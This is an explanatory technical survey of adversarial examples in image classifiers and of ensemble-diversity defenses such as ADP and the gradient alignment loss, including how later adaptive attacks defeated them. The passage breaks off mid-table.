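# Training diverse ensembles to resist transferable adversarial examples

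## Why adversarial examples transfer, and why a diverse ensemble might stop them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images. An altered image that fools one network often fools others that different people trained separately. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker prepare an image on their own network and use it against one whose workings they have never seen.

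An ensemble is a group of networks, called members, that all process the same input. A fixed rule merges their outputs into one prediction, called the combined output. Researchers have long used ensembles to raise accuracy, and since 2019 several groups have also proposed them as a defense. If the members have different weaknesses, the others should outvote a member that an image fools.

### Attacks, and the measurement of robustness

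Suppose a classifier $g$ gives an image a score for each class and correctly assigns the image $x$ to class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as any valid image $z$ for which

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

The distance $d$ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 8/255, about 0.031, allows each pixel value to change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

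Training a network adjusts its parameters to lower a loss $L$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The standard way to do so is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right).$$

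$\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient, the direction in which changing the image raises the loss fastest. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel changed by more than epsilon back to that limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size epsilon.

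PGD needs the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them can mount a white-box attack. An attacker who lacks them can run PGD on a substitute network, the surrogate, and submit the result to the target. This transfer attack is usually the weaker threat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. They had hardened it by adversarial training, which runs PGD against the network as it learns and trains it on the results:

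$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Percentages like these are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and epsilon. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. The bound can be very loose under gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Even multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this. It changes none of the network's decisions, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in almost this state, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work again.

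Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a subtler case. A large image classifier, hardened by training on single-step attacks only, misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack used the classifier's own gradients and 36.3% when the same attack used the gradients of a different, undefended network. An outsider should not do better than someone with full access, so a result of this kind is a warning that the gradients are misleading. (The method in the paper's title trains a single model on adversarial examples transferred from fixed, pre-trained networks, and is a different method from the ensembles discussed here.)

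Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, to make such failures harder to miss. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. Across more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defense. An adaptive attack, designed for a specific defense, may reduce robust accuracy further.

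### Why separately trained networks fail together

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies transfer by counting the directions in which an image is vulnerable. For two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it searched each image for perturbations at right angles to one another that all fooled the first network. There were 44 such directions on average, and about 25 of them also fooled the second network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Adversarial examples thus fill a region with many dimensions, and the regions of two networks overlap. The overlap was much smaller for a pair of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, where about two of 15 directions transferred.

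The same study compared decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes from one class to another. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. An attack that overshoots one boundary by a modest amount therefore tends to cross the other.

However, models' vulnerabilities do not always overlap. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, even though direct attacks work on both. The hope behind diverse ensembles is that their members, though each vulnerable, will be vulnerable to different adversarial examples.

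The most influential explanation of the overlap comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and for two classes labeled $y=\pm1$ they call it useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

A useful feature is also robust if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

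$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

Non-robust features predict the label well on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with changes that people do not see.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then used that class as its new label. For example, a slightly noisy picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labeled test images when the new class was random, and 43.7% when it followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently matched the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class, and networks trained on the same data are likely to learn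 the same patterns. A further test supports this. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on such a set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested non-robust features under three kinds of training that do not use labels. In the worst case, networks trained only on non-robust features retained 31% of the performance of networks trained on natural CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79% for robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in these different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This weakens the claim that they are genuine features of the world, but it does little to help an ensemble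 whose members all learn from the same labels in the same way, since those members would still find the same shortcuts.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They observe that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and changing one disturbs others. In a small artificial task, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different models became more similar. They offer this explanation as a complement to that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that the field still has no widely accepted explanation. On either account, training on similar data tends to give networks similar weaknesses, and a diverse ensemble has to counteract this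 tendency.

Ensemble members have to differ in how their answers respond to changes in the image, and superficial differences are not enough. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) trained one network on MNIST and fourteen more on reversibly transformed versions of the same digits. About half of the FGSM examples made on the first network still fooled the others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers the extreme case of two networks that compute exactly the same function through different internal representations, where every attack on the input transfers.

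### Merging the members' outputs

Let member $i$ of $N$ produce a raw score, or logit, $z_{i,k}(x)$ for each class $k$. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities $p_{i,k}(x)$ that add up to 1. Three aggregation rules are in common use:

- Averaging probabilities: $\arg\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_{i,k}(x)$
- Averaging logits: $\arg\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,k}(x)$
- Majority vote: $\arg\max_k \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\arg\max_j z_{i,j}(x) = k]$, which counts how many members choose each class

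How an ensemble combines its members' predictions affects how well it resists attack. Suppose there are two classes, and two of three members give the true class a probability of 0.55 while the third, badly fooled, gives it 0.01. A majority vote is still correct, but the average probability of the true class is 0.37, so averaging gives the wrong answer. Averaging logits makes the ensemble more vulnerable still, because a logit has no upper limit and one member can outweigh all the rest. Majority voting avoids this, but the vote count does not change smoothly with the image, so it gives PGD no useful gradient. An attack that fails against a vote may therefore have failed only because of gradient masking.

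### The argument from independence

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) represents each member's adversarial directions as a circle. To fool the ensemble, a perturbation has to lie where several circles overlap, so training that reduces the overlap should leave fewer perturbations that work.

A short calculation shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose an attack fools each of five members with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A majority vote fails when at least three members fail:

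$$\binom{5}{3}0.3^3\,0.7^2+\binom{5}{4}0.3^4\,0.7+0.3^5 \approx 0.163 .$$

The ensemble fails about half as often as a single member. With 25 members the figure falls below 0.02.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a general bound of this kind. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform almost as well as the best one on a given task. For an odd number $k$ of models drawn from it, each fooled independently with probability at most $p<\tfrac12$, they show that

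$$\Pr(\text{majority fooled}) \le e^{-k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\frac12\|p)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{k},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For five members and $p=0.3$ the bound is about 0.65, far above the exact 0.163. Its value lies in the exponent, which shows that the risk shrinks exponentially as members are added.

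A second theorem drops independence and assumes only that the correlation between any two members' failures is at most $\rho$:

$$\Pr(\text{majority fooled}) \le \frac{V}{V + k(\tfrac12-p)^2}, \qquad V = p(1-p)\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

This bound no longer goes to zero as the ensemble grows. With $p=0.3$ and a correlation of only 0.1, it stays above 0.34.

It is reasonable to assume that members fail independently when errors are accidental, but not when an attacker chooses the input. Five members that each fail 30% of the time produce 1.5 failures per image on average. An attacker who could arrange those failures in groups of exactly three would defeat the majority on half of all images, compared with 30% for a single network. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on several models at once could in theory cancel the benefit of diversity, but they argue that such attacks require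 a lot of computation and may not always exist, and they support this with experiments on decision trees. Computation is less of an obstacle with neural networks, because an attacker can average the members' losses and needs only one gradient per member at each step. Warren He and colleagues concluded in 2017 that an ensemble of weak defenses is not strong. The first diversity penalties, two years later, tried to do better by training members to have different weaknesses.

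### Three tests of an ensemble

Papers on diverse ensembles support their claims with three tests. The first attacks a single member and counts how often the result fools another member, which gives the within-ensemble transfer rate. The second builds the attack on an outside surrogate and submits it to the ensemble. The third, a white-box attack on the combined output, is the most demanding. If no image within epsilon changes the combined output, then no image built on a member or a surrogate within that limit can change it either, but an ensemble that resists those transferred images may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack.

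For example, suppose one member responds only to the left half of an image and another only to the right half. A perturbation made for the first has no effect on the second, so the within-ensemble transfer rate is zero. But epsilon limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can perturb both halves at full strength and fool both members with a single image.

Results with an outside surrogate depend on which one the tester picks. Kariyappa and Qureshi gave their attacker the target's training data and architecture, along with a surrogate ensemble of five networks, because they had found that an ensemble produced more transferable examples than a single model. A less suitable surrogate makes the defense look stronger than it is. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns that low transfer may reflect a mismatch between source and target rather than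 robustness in the target. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found such mismatches between an ordinary and a hardened network of the same architecture, while attacks could transfer more readily between hardened networks of different architectures. An ensemble that resists attacks from ordinary networks may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks from a copy trained the same way.

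The size of epsilon also changes what a test measures. Wang and colleagues point out that at 16/255, a common setting in transfer studies, the distortion alone can lower accuracy, whether or not the models share any weakness. They use 4/255 for their main test. The ensemble papers discussed below report results at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 8/255, among other values, so their scores cannot be compared directly. A defense that scores 50% at 0.01 may well be weaker than one that scores 30% at 8/255. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiments, a five-member ensemble with no diversity training kept 28.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against transferred FGSM examples at 0.03, and 13.1% at 0.09.

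## Making members disagree about the wrong answers: adaptive diversity promoting training

One of the first diversity penalties acts on the probabilities that members give to wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues called the method adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). Every member should classify a dog as a dog, but if one member ranks "cat" second, another should rank something else second, such as "truck".

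Earlier work on ensembles usually defined diversity by the members' errors. That suits weak classifiers, which make many errors. Deep networks fit almost their whole training set, so penalizing them for making the same errors mostly pushes some of them to be wrong. Pang and colleagues therefore define diversity using only the members' predictions for the incorrect labels. These are the labels an adversarial example could produce, and Pang and colleagues argue that inconsistency in these predictions should make adversarial examples harder to transfer from one member to another.

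Disagreement of this kind also makes it harder to change the ensemble's prediction, which is the label with the highest average probability across members. Suppose an attack has pushed the average probability of the true label down to 0.3. If the members agree on one wrong label, that label has 0.7 and the ensemble predicts it. If they spread the 0.7 evenly over the nine wrong labels of CIFAR-10, each has only 0.078 and the ensemble still predicts the true label. With this even spread, an attack has to push the true label below 0.1 to change the prediction, rather than below 0.5 when the members agree on one wrong label.

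### The penalty

Take an image with true label $y$, and let $p_{i,k}$ be the probability that member $i$ of $N$ gives to class $k$ of $C$. Delete the entry for $y$ and scale what remains to length 1:

$$u_i = \frac{p_{i,\setminus y}}{\|p_{i,\setminus y}\|_2}.$$

With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, ensemble diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\left(U^\top U\right).$$

The entries of $U^\top U$ are the cosines of the angles between members' vectors, and the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. The determinant is 1 when all the vectors are at right angles and 0 when two coincide. For two members, it is $1-\cos^2\theta$. If each of the two spreads its remaining probability evenly over three wrong labels, the diversity is 1 when they share no label, 0.89 when they share one, 0.56 when they share two and 0 when they share all three. Probabilities are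 never negative, so two vectors can be at right angles only if no wrong label receives probability from both members.

The definition limits an ensemble to nine members on a ten-class task. Ten or more vectors in nine dimensions always span zero volume, so the determinant of a larger ensemble is zero whatever its members predict. Pang and colleagues timed their method on CIFAR-10 with 20 members and found that it added less than 10% to training time. With that many members, the diversity term still takes computing time, but training cannot raise the determinant above zero.

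The full training loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADP}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{i,y} \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}.$$

The sum is the ordinary classification loss of all members. The combined output is $\bar p$, and its Shannon entropy, $H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$, grows as the probability spreads over more classes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two added terms ($\alpha$ is not PGD's step size here). All members train at the same time on the same images because the added terms depend on all members' predictions.

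The entropy term may look like an extra, but the diversity term has no effect on the optimum without it. Scaling the vectors to length 1 discards their size. A member that gives 0.0001 to each of three wrong labels has exactly the same $u_i$ as one that gives 0.1 to each. The members can therefore satisfy the determinant with vanishingly small probabilities while the classification loss drives the true label toward 1. This is Theorem 1 of the paper: with $\alpha=0$, for any $\beta$, the optimum is for every member to put all its probability on the true label, just as if there were no penalty. (At that exact point nothing remains to normalize, so the members approach it without reaching it.)

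With the entropy term alone, the optimum resembles label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to be less than fully certain. Theorem 2 states that every member gives the true label the same probability $\bar p_y$, which solves

$$\frac{1}{\bar p_y} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\log\frac{\bar p_y\,(C-1)}{1-\bar p_y},$$

and that the combined output divides the rest evenly over the wrong labels. The entropy term constrains only this average. Three members that all spread their remaining probability over all nine wrong labels satisfy it, and so do three members that each use a different three. The diversity term decides between such solutions. When $C-1$ is divisible by $N$, the optimum under the full penalty splits the wrong labels into equal groups, one for each member.

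With three members and ten classes, each member might give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 to each of three wrong labels:

| | dog | first three wrong labels | next three | last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 each | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 each |
| Combined output | 0.7 | 0.033 each | 0.033 each | 0.033 each |

A value of 0.7 corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1.41$. Pang and colleagues used $\alpha=2$, which gives about 0.59 for the true label and 0.137 for each of a member's three wrong ones. The method is called "adaptive" because the grouping can change from image to image. A member may associate one picture of a dog with cars, frogs and ships, and another with planes, trucks and cats, so the classes it may confuse are not fixed in advance.

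They also considered defining diversity as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. They rejected it because the resulting loss has no optimum with all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and because the penalty can outweigh the classification loss and favor a wrong prediction.

### The reported gains

The main experiments used three ResNet-20s, small convolutional networks with 20 layers, and white-box attacks on the combined output. Besides FGSM and PGD, the attacks included BIM, which is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point near it, and MIM, which adds momentum to BIM. JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that works. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows, in percent:

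| Attack | No penalty | Entropy term only | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.02 | 36.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| BIM, epsilon 0.01 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| PGD, epsilon 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| PGD, epsilon 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| MIM, epsilon 0.01 | 23.8 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| JSMA, weaker setting | 29.5 | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| C&W, strongest setting | 18.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 |

Under PGD at 0.01, the full penalty raised accuracy by 25 points, and the entropy term alone raised it by almost 20. The determinant, which gives the method its name, added 5.2 points there and less than 3 under BIM and MIM. It helped more under JSMA and the strongest C&W setting, where the entropy term alone helped little.

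This comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of diversity from that of reduced confidence. Pang and colleagues measured the determinant on the CIFAR-10 test images and found it much larger with the entropy term alone than with no penalty, since that term leaves members free to differ. Part of the 20 points could come from this added diversity rather than from reduced confidence. Label smoothing applied to each member separately would have been a better control, because it lowers confidence while pushing every member toward the same even spread over the wrong labels.

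With this method, the ensemble's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although the individual members' error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%.

The gains were smaller in other settings. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose only from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the 99 wrong labels, each of which receives so little probability that training has trouble adjusting it. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised a five-member ensemble's accuracy under the same attack from 37.4% to 44.2%, even though nine wrong labels cannot be divided evenly among five members. Pang and colleagues present this as evidence that even division is not essential. But going from three members to five raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by 14 points and lowered the ADP ensemble's by four, so the penalty's advantage shrank from 25 points to seven.

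Pang and colleagues also reported that fewer adversarial examples transferred between members after ADP training. They proposed using the determinant to detect attacks too strong for the ensemble to resist, since its value tends to differ between ordinary and adversarial images. They tested this detection method with stronger settings of the same standard attacks. An attacker who knew about it could include the determinant in the attack's objective.

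### The 2020 re-evaluation

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. They included ADP because it appeared to be among the strongest ensemble defenses. Its loss seemed unlikely to cause gradient masking, so they expected standard attacks to work if run properly.

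Several things in the original results made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. The evaluation used many attacks, but they were not varied. BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that when one fails the others probably fail too, and FGSM should always be weaker than any of them. PGD, BIM and MIM had also run for only ten steps, each a tenth of epsilon. C&W and a related attack had run for 1,000 steps, which they considered low because both attacks spend many of their steps tuning an internal setting.

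The short run handicaps PGD. Ten steps of a tenth of epsilon move a pixel by at most epsilon, but the allowed range is twice as wide, from epsilon below the original value to epsilon above it. PGD starts each pixel at a random place in that range, so about half the pixels start on the wrong side of their original value and cannot reach the opposite limit. BIM starts each pixel at its original value and can just reach either limit, provided that the gradient never changes sign on the way.

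This may also explain why Tramèr and colleagues found that BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting point. The pattern holds for most of the CIFAR-10 results. On MNIST, PGD did more damage, and the gap was far larger. At epsilon 0.15, the ADP ensemble kept 73.6% accuracy under BIM and 41.0% under PGD. Such a difference between two nearly identical attacks, in either direction, is a sign that at least one of them stopped well short of the worst case.

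Their remaining warning sign needs a correction. They found it implausible that ADP, which never sees an adversarial example in training, should beat adversarial training, and they cited 30.4% against 27.8% at epsilon 0.02. In the tables of Pang and colleagues, 30.4% is ADP's accuracy under PGD, while 27.8% is that of an adversarially trained ensemble under BIM. Matching the attacks gives a mixed picture:

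| Attack | ADP | Adversarial training on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.04 | 46.2 | 43.2 |
| BIM, epsilon 0.02 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| PGD, epsilon 0.02 | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| MIM, epsilon 0.02 | 35.9 | 32.7 |

ADP does worse than the adversarially trained ensemble under PGD, the attack in the cited comparison, and better under the other three attacks. The suspicion was therefore reasonable, even though the numbers offered for it do not match. The adversarially trained ensemble was also a weaker baseline than Tramèr and colleagues' term "state-of-the-art" suggests, because it consisted of small networks and half of the images in each training batch were unaltered. The much larger network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 46% accuracy at 8/255, an epsilon more than 1.5 times as large.

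Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released, using the evaluation code released with it, so a faulty reconstruction cannot explain the outcome. They used CIFAR-10 and epsilon 0.01, for which the original accuracy was 48.4%.

They first tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. Ten steps could now move a pixel across the whole range and partway back. This one change brought ADP's accuracy close to the 23.4% of the ensemble trained without the penalty, though that ensemble was tested only with the original weak attack, and its accuracy would presumably have fallen too.

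The next test ran PGD for more steps, which reduced accuracy to 20% after 50 steps and 10% after 250. Running it for longer made no further difference. The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, and its direction keeps changing on a curved surface, so the attack needs many steps to follow it. The plateau at 250 steps is evidence that PGD had converged, which the original ten-step test could not provide.

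Converged attacks can still end at a poor local optimum, so Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD three times on each image from different random starting points and counted the image as misclassified if any run succeeded. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 7%.

The surviving images seemed hard for PGD in particular, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel and Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). This attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, far from the original, and follows the decision boundary back toward the original, looking for the closest adversarial example. Gradients are most likely to be informative near the boundary, whereas PGD depends on the gradients near the original image. Tramèr and colleagues produced the starting images with 20 steps of PGD at epsilon 0.15, fifteen times the limit for the final image.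 Twenty steps along the boundary reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions on the remaining images reduced it to 0%.

The attack exploited nothing specific to ADP. It used the standard loss and targeted the ensemble's averaged output, as in the original evaluation. Pang and colleagues had chosen the right test, a white-box attack on the combined output, but stopped it too early. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the version with the full penalty. The version with entropy alone had scored lower under every CIFAR-10 attack in the original paper, so there is little reason to think it would have survived.

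The result is consistent with the lower transfer between members that Pang and colleagues reported, because low transfer between members does not protect the ensemble's combined output.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested attacks on ADP and other defenses. ADP's accuracy on unaltered images was 94.1%, and later researchers cited the paper's white-box results as support for the 2020 finding. A 2022 re-evaluation, discussed below, tested ADP again with an attack built for ensembles.

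### An attacker who can only ask for labels

A defense that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of it might still hinder one who knows less. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) tested this on nine defenses. They included ADP because they thought its diversity might weaken transfer attacks.

Their attacker cannot see the ensemble's parameters or probabilities but can submit images and read the labels that come back. The attacker also has some or all of the training images. The attack proceeds in these steps:

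1. Submit the training images to the ensemble and replace their original labels with its answers.
2. Train a surrogate, a modest convolutional network, on the relabeled images.
3. Alter the images in the directions that change the surrogate's output most, ask the ensemble to label the new images, and train again. The attacker repeats this a few times.
4. Use the surrogate for a transfer attack on the ensemble.

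Mahmood and colleagues call this an adaptive black-box attack because the surrogate learns to imitate the particular defense. They also ran a non-adaptive version, in which the surrogate trains on the original labels and the attacker never queries the ensemble. The ADP ensemble had three ResNet-56s, which are larger than the ResNet-20, and was trained with the weights that Pang and colleagues recommended. The undefended baseline was a single ResNet-56. Epsilon was 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

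Against the non-adaptive attack, ADP was level with the single network or slightly better. Accuracy under MIM was 38.5% for ADP and 38.4% for the single network, and under PGD it was 48.5% and 45.5%. The adaptive attack reversed the order. With all the training images available to the attacker, Mahmood and colleagues measured the following accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack run on the surrogate | Single undefended network | ADP ensemble |
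|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| BIM | 38.7 | 22.4 |
| PGD | 37.4 | 22.6 |
| MIM | 25.9 | 14.7 |

ADP trailed the single network by about as much when the attacker had half the training images, with 22.7% accuracy under MIM compared with 42.6%. With only 1% of the images, the attack was weak against both, but ADP's accuracy was still lower, at 73.1% compared with 79.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, the two were almost equal under MIM when the attacker had all the training images.

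Mahmood and colleagues could not adequately explain the deficit on CIFAR-10, which surprised them because ADP was more accurate than the single network on unaltered images. They did not test three ResNet-56s trained without the penalty, so the deficit could come from ADP or from some property that makes ensembles easier to imitate. The lack of a benefit is less puzzling, because ADP discourages transfer from one member to another. Here the surrogate learns the ensemble's combined answers, so differences among the members need not matter.

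### Predictions at a point and behavior around it

ADP's penalty does carry over to ordinary images that the ensemble has not seen, as the measurements on test images showed. An attacked image is a different matter. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$p_{i,k}(x+\delta) \approx p_{i,k}(x) + \nabla_x\, p_{i,k}(x)\cdot\delta .$$

The penalty affects the first term on the right at the training images, but the attack works through the second term, which the penalty does not include. Members can therefore have perfectly diverse predictions at $x$ and still respond in the same way to every change in $x$.

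In the worked example, a small change to the image is enough to do this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that all three members are sensitive to the same faint pattern, so that moving any one value across its full range, from 0 to 1, changes the true label's logit by only 0.1. An attacker who moves every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers that logit by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 3.07$ in each member. The combined probability of "dog" falls from 0.7 to 0.098, and each wrong label rises from 0.033 to 0.100, so the ensemble is now wrong. Each member's probabilities for the wrong labels keep the same proportions, so the determinant is still exactly 1. The members still disagree completely about the wrong labels, even though all three now misclassify the image.

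In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) made a broader version of this criticism. They placed ADP in a family of methods that define diversity by predictions on the training set, and argued that such methods do nothing to make members differ where there is no data. Their experiments did not include ADP or adversarial attacks. They used small networks and represented the family mainly with negative correlation learning, an older method that penalizes similar errors.

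Negative correlation learning was hard to control on artificial two-dimensional data with gaps between the clusters. A weak penalty produced two identical decision boundaries, and a strong one made one model no better than guessing. At a carefully chosen strength in between, the boundaries moved apart among the training points but did not change outside them. Ross and colleagues also trained on the half of each of several real datasets closest to the origin and tested on the rest. On a dataset of radar measurements, negative correlation learning scored 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the two classes, and independently trained networks scored 0.87. Their own method, which constrains how the models change around each point, scored 0.96.

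That method starts from a question close to the attacker's: if someone alters $x$ in the direction that raises model $g$'s output fastest, how much does model $f$'s output change? For a small step of size $\epsilon$ along $g$'s gradient, the same first-order approximation gives

$$f\big(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)\big) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x).$$

The change is close to zero when the two input gradients are at right angles, whatever the models predict at $x$ itself.

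## Pushing the members' gradients apart: the gradient alignment loss

When two members' input gradients point the same way, a small input change that raises one member's loss also raises the other's. Kariyappa and Qureshi penalize this alignment with diversity training, which adds a term called the gradient alignment loss (GAL) to the ordinary classification loss. They claim robustness only against transfer attacks, and they report no accuracy under white-box attack.

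### The penalty

Let $g_i = \nabla_x L_i(x,y)$ be the input gradient of member $i$'s loss. The cosine similarity of two gradients measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. For two members, Kariyappa and Qureshi consider −1 ideal, because a small step that raises one loss then lowers the other. For larger ensembles they start from coherence, the cosine similarity of the most closely aligned pair:

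$$\text{coherence}=\max_{i<j}\,\cos(g_i,g_j).$$

The maximum is not a smooth function, since a different pair can suddenly become the worst one, and gradient descent would minimize it slowly. They therefore replace it with a smooth approximation known as LogSumExp:

$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(g_i,g_j)\big).$$

This approximation is loose because cosines only range from −1 to 1, so GAL behaves more like a penalty on the average pair than on the worst one. Five members form ten pairs. If the gradients in every pair are at right angles, GAL is $\log 10\approx 2.30$. If one pair then becomes perfectly aligned, coherence jumps from 0 to 1 but GAL rises only to 2.46. Ten pairs that each have a cosine of 0.2 give 2.50, so GAL penalizes slight alignment in every pair more than perfect alignment in one.

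Three or more gradients cannot all point in opposite directions to one another. If $N$ gradients are scaled to length 1, their sum has squared length $N+2\sum_{i<j}\cos(g_i,g_j)$. This cannot be negative, so the average cosine between pairs is at least $-1/(N-1)$. The limit is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five, and it approaches zero as the ensemble grows.

The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{GAL}.$$

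Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\lambda=0.5$ after finding that it gave a good compromise between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness.

They also had to replace the networks' ReLU functions with leaky ReLU. Most image classifiers use ReLU, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Because its slope is zero for negative inputs, many entries in the input gradients are zero. Many of the products summed in the cosine are then zero too, and training cannot adjust the network through them. Leaky ReLU avoids this by giving negative inputs a small slope.

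Training with GAL is slow because it requires differentiating the input gradients. *DVERGE* (2020), which proposes a different ensemble defense discussed below, reports a training time of 7.5 hours for three ResNet-20s with GAL, compared with one hour for ordinary training on the same processor.

### The transfer tests

The attacks raised the average loss of the five-member surrogate ensemble described earlier. For a target of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 0.03, Kariyappa and Qureshi measured the following accuracies, in percent:

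| Training of the target | Unaltered images | FGSM | BIM | MIM | PGD with C&W loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 28.8 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 18.7 |
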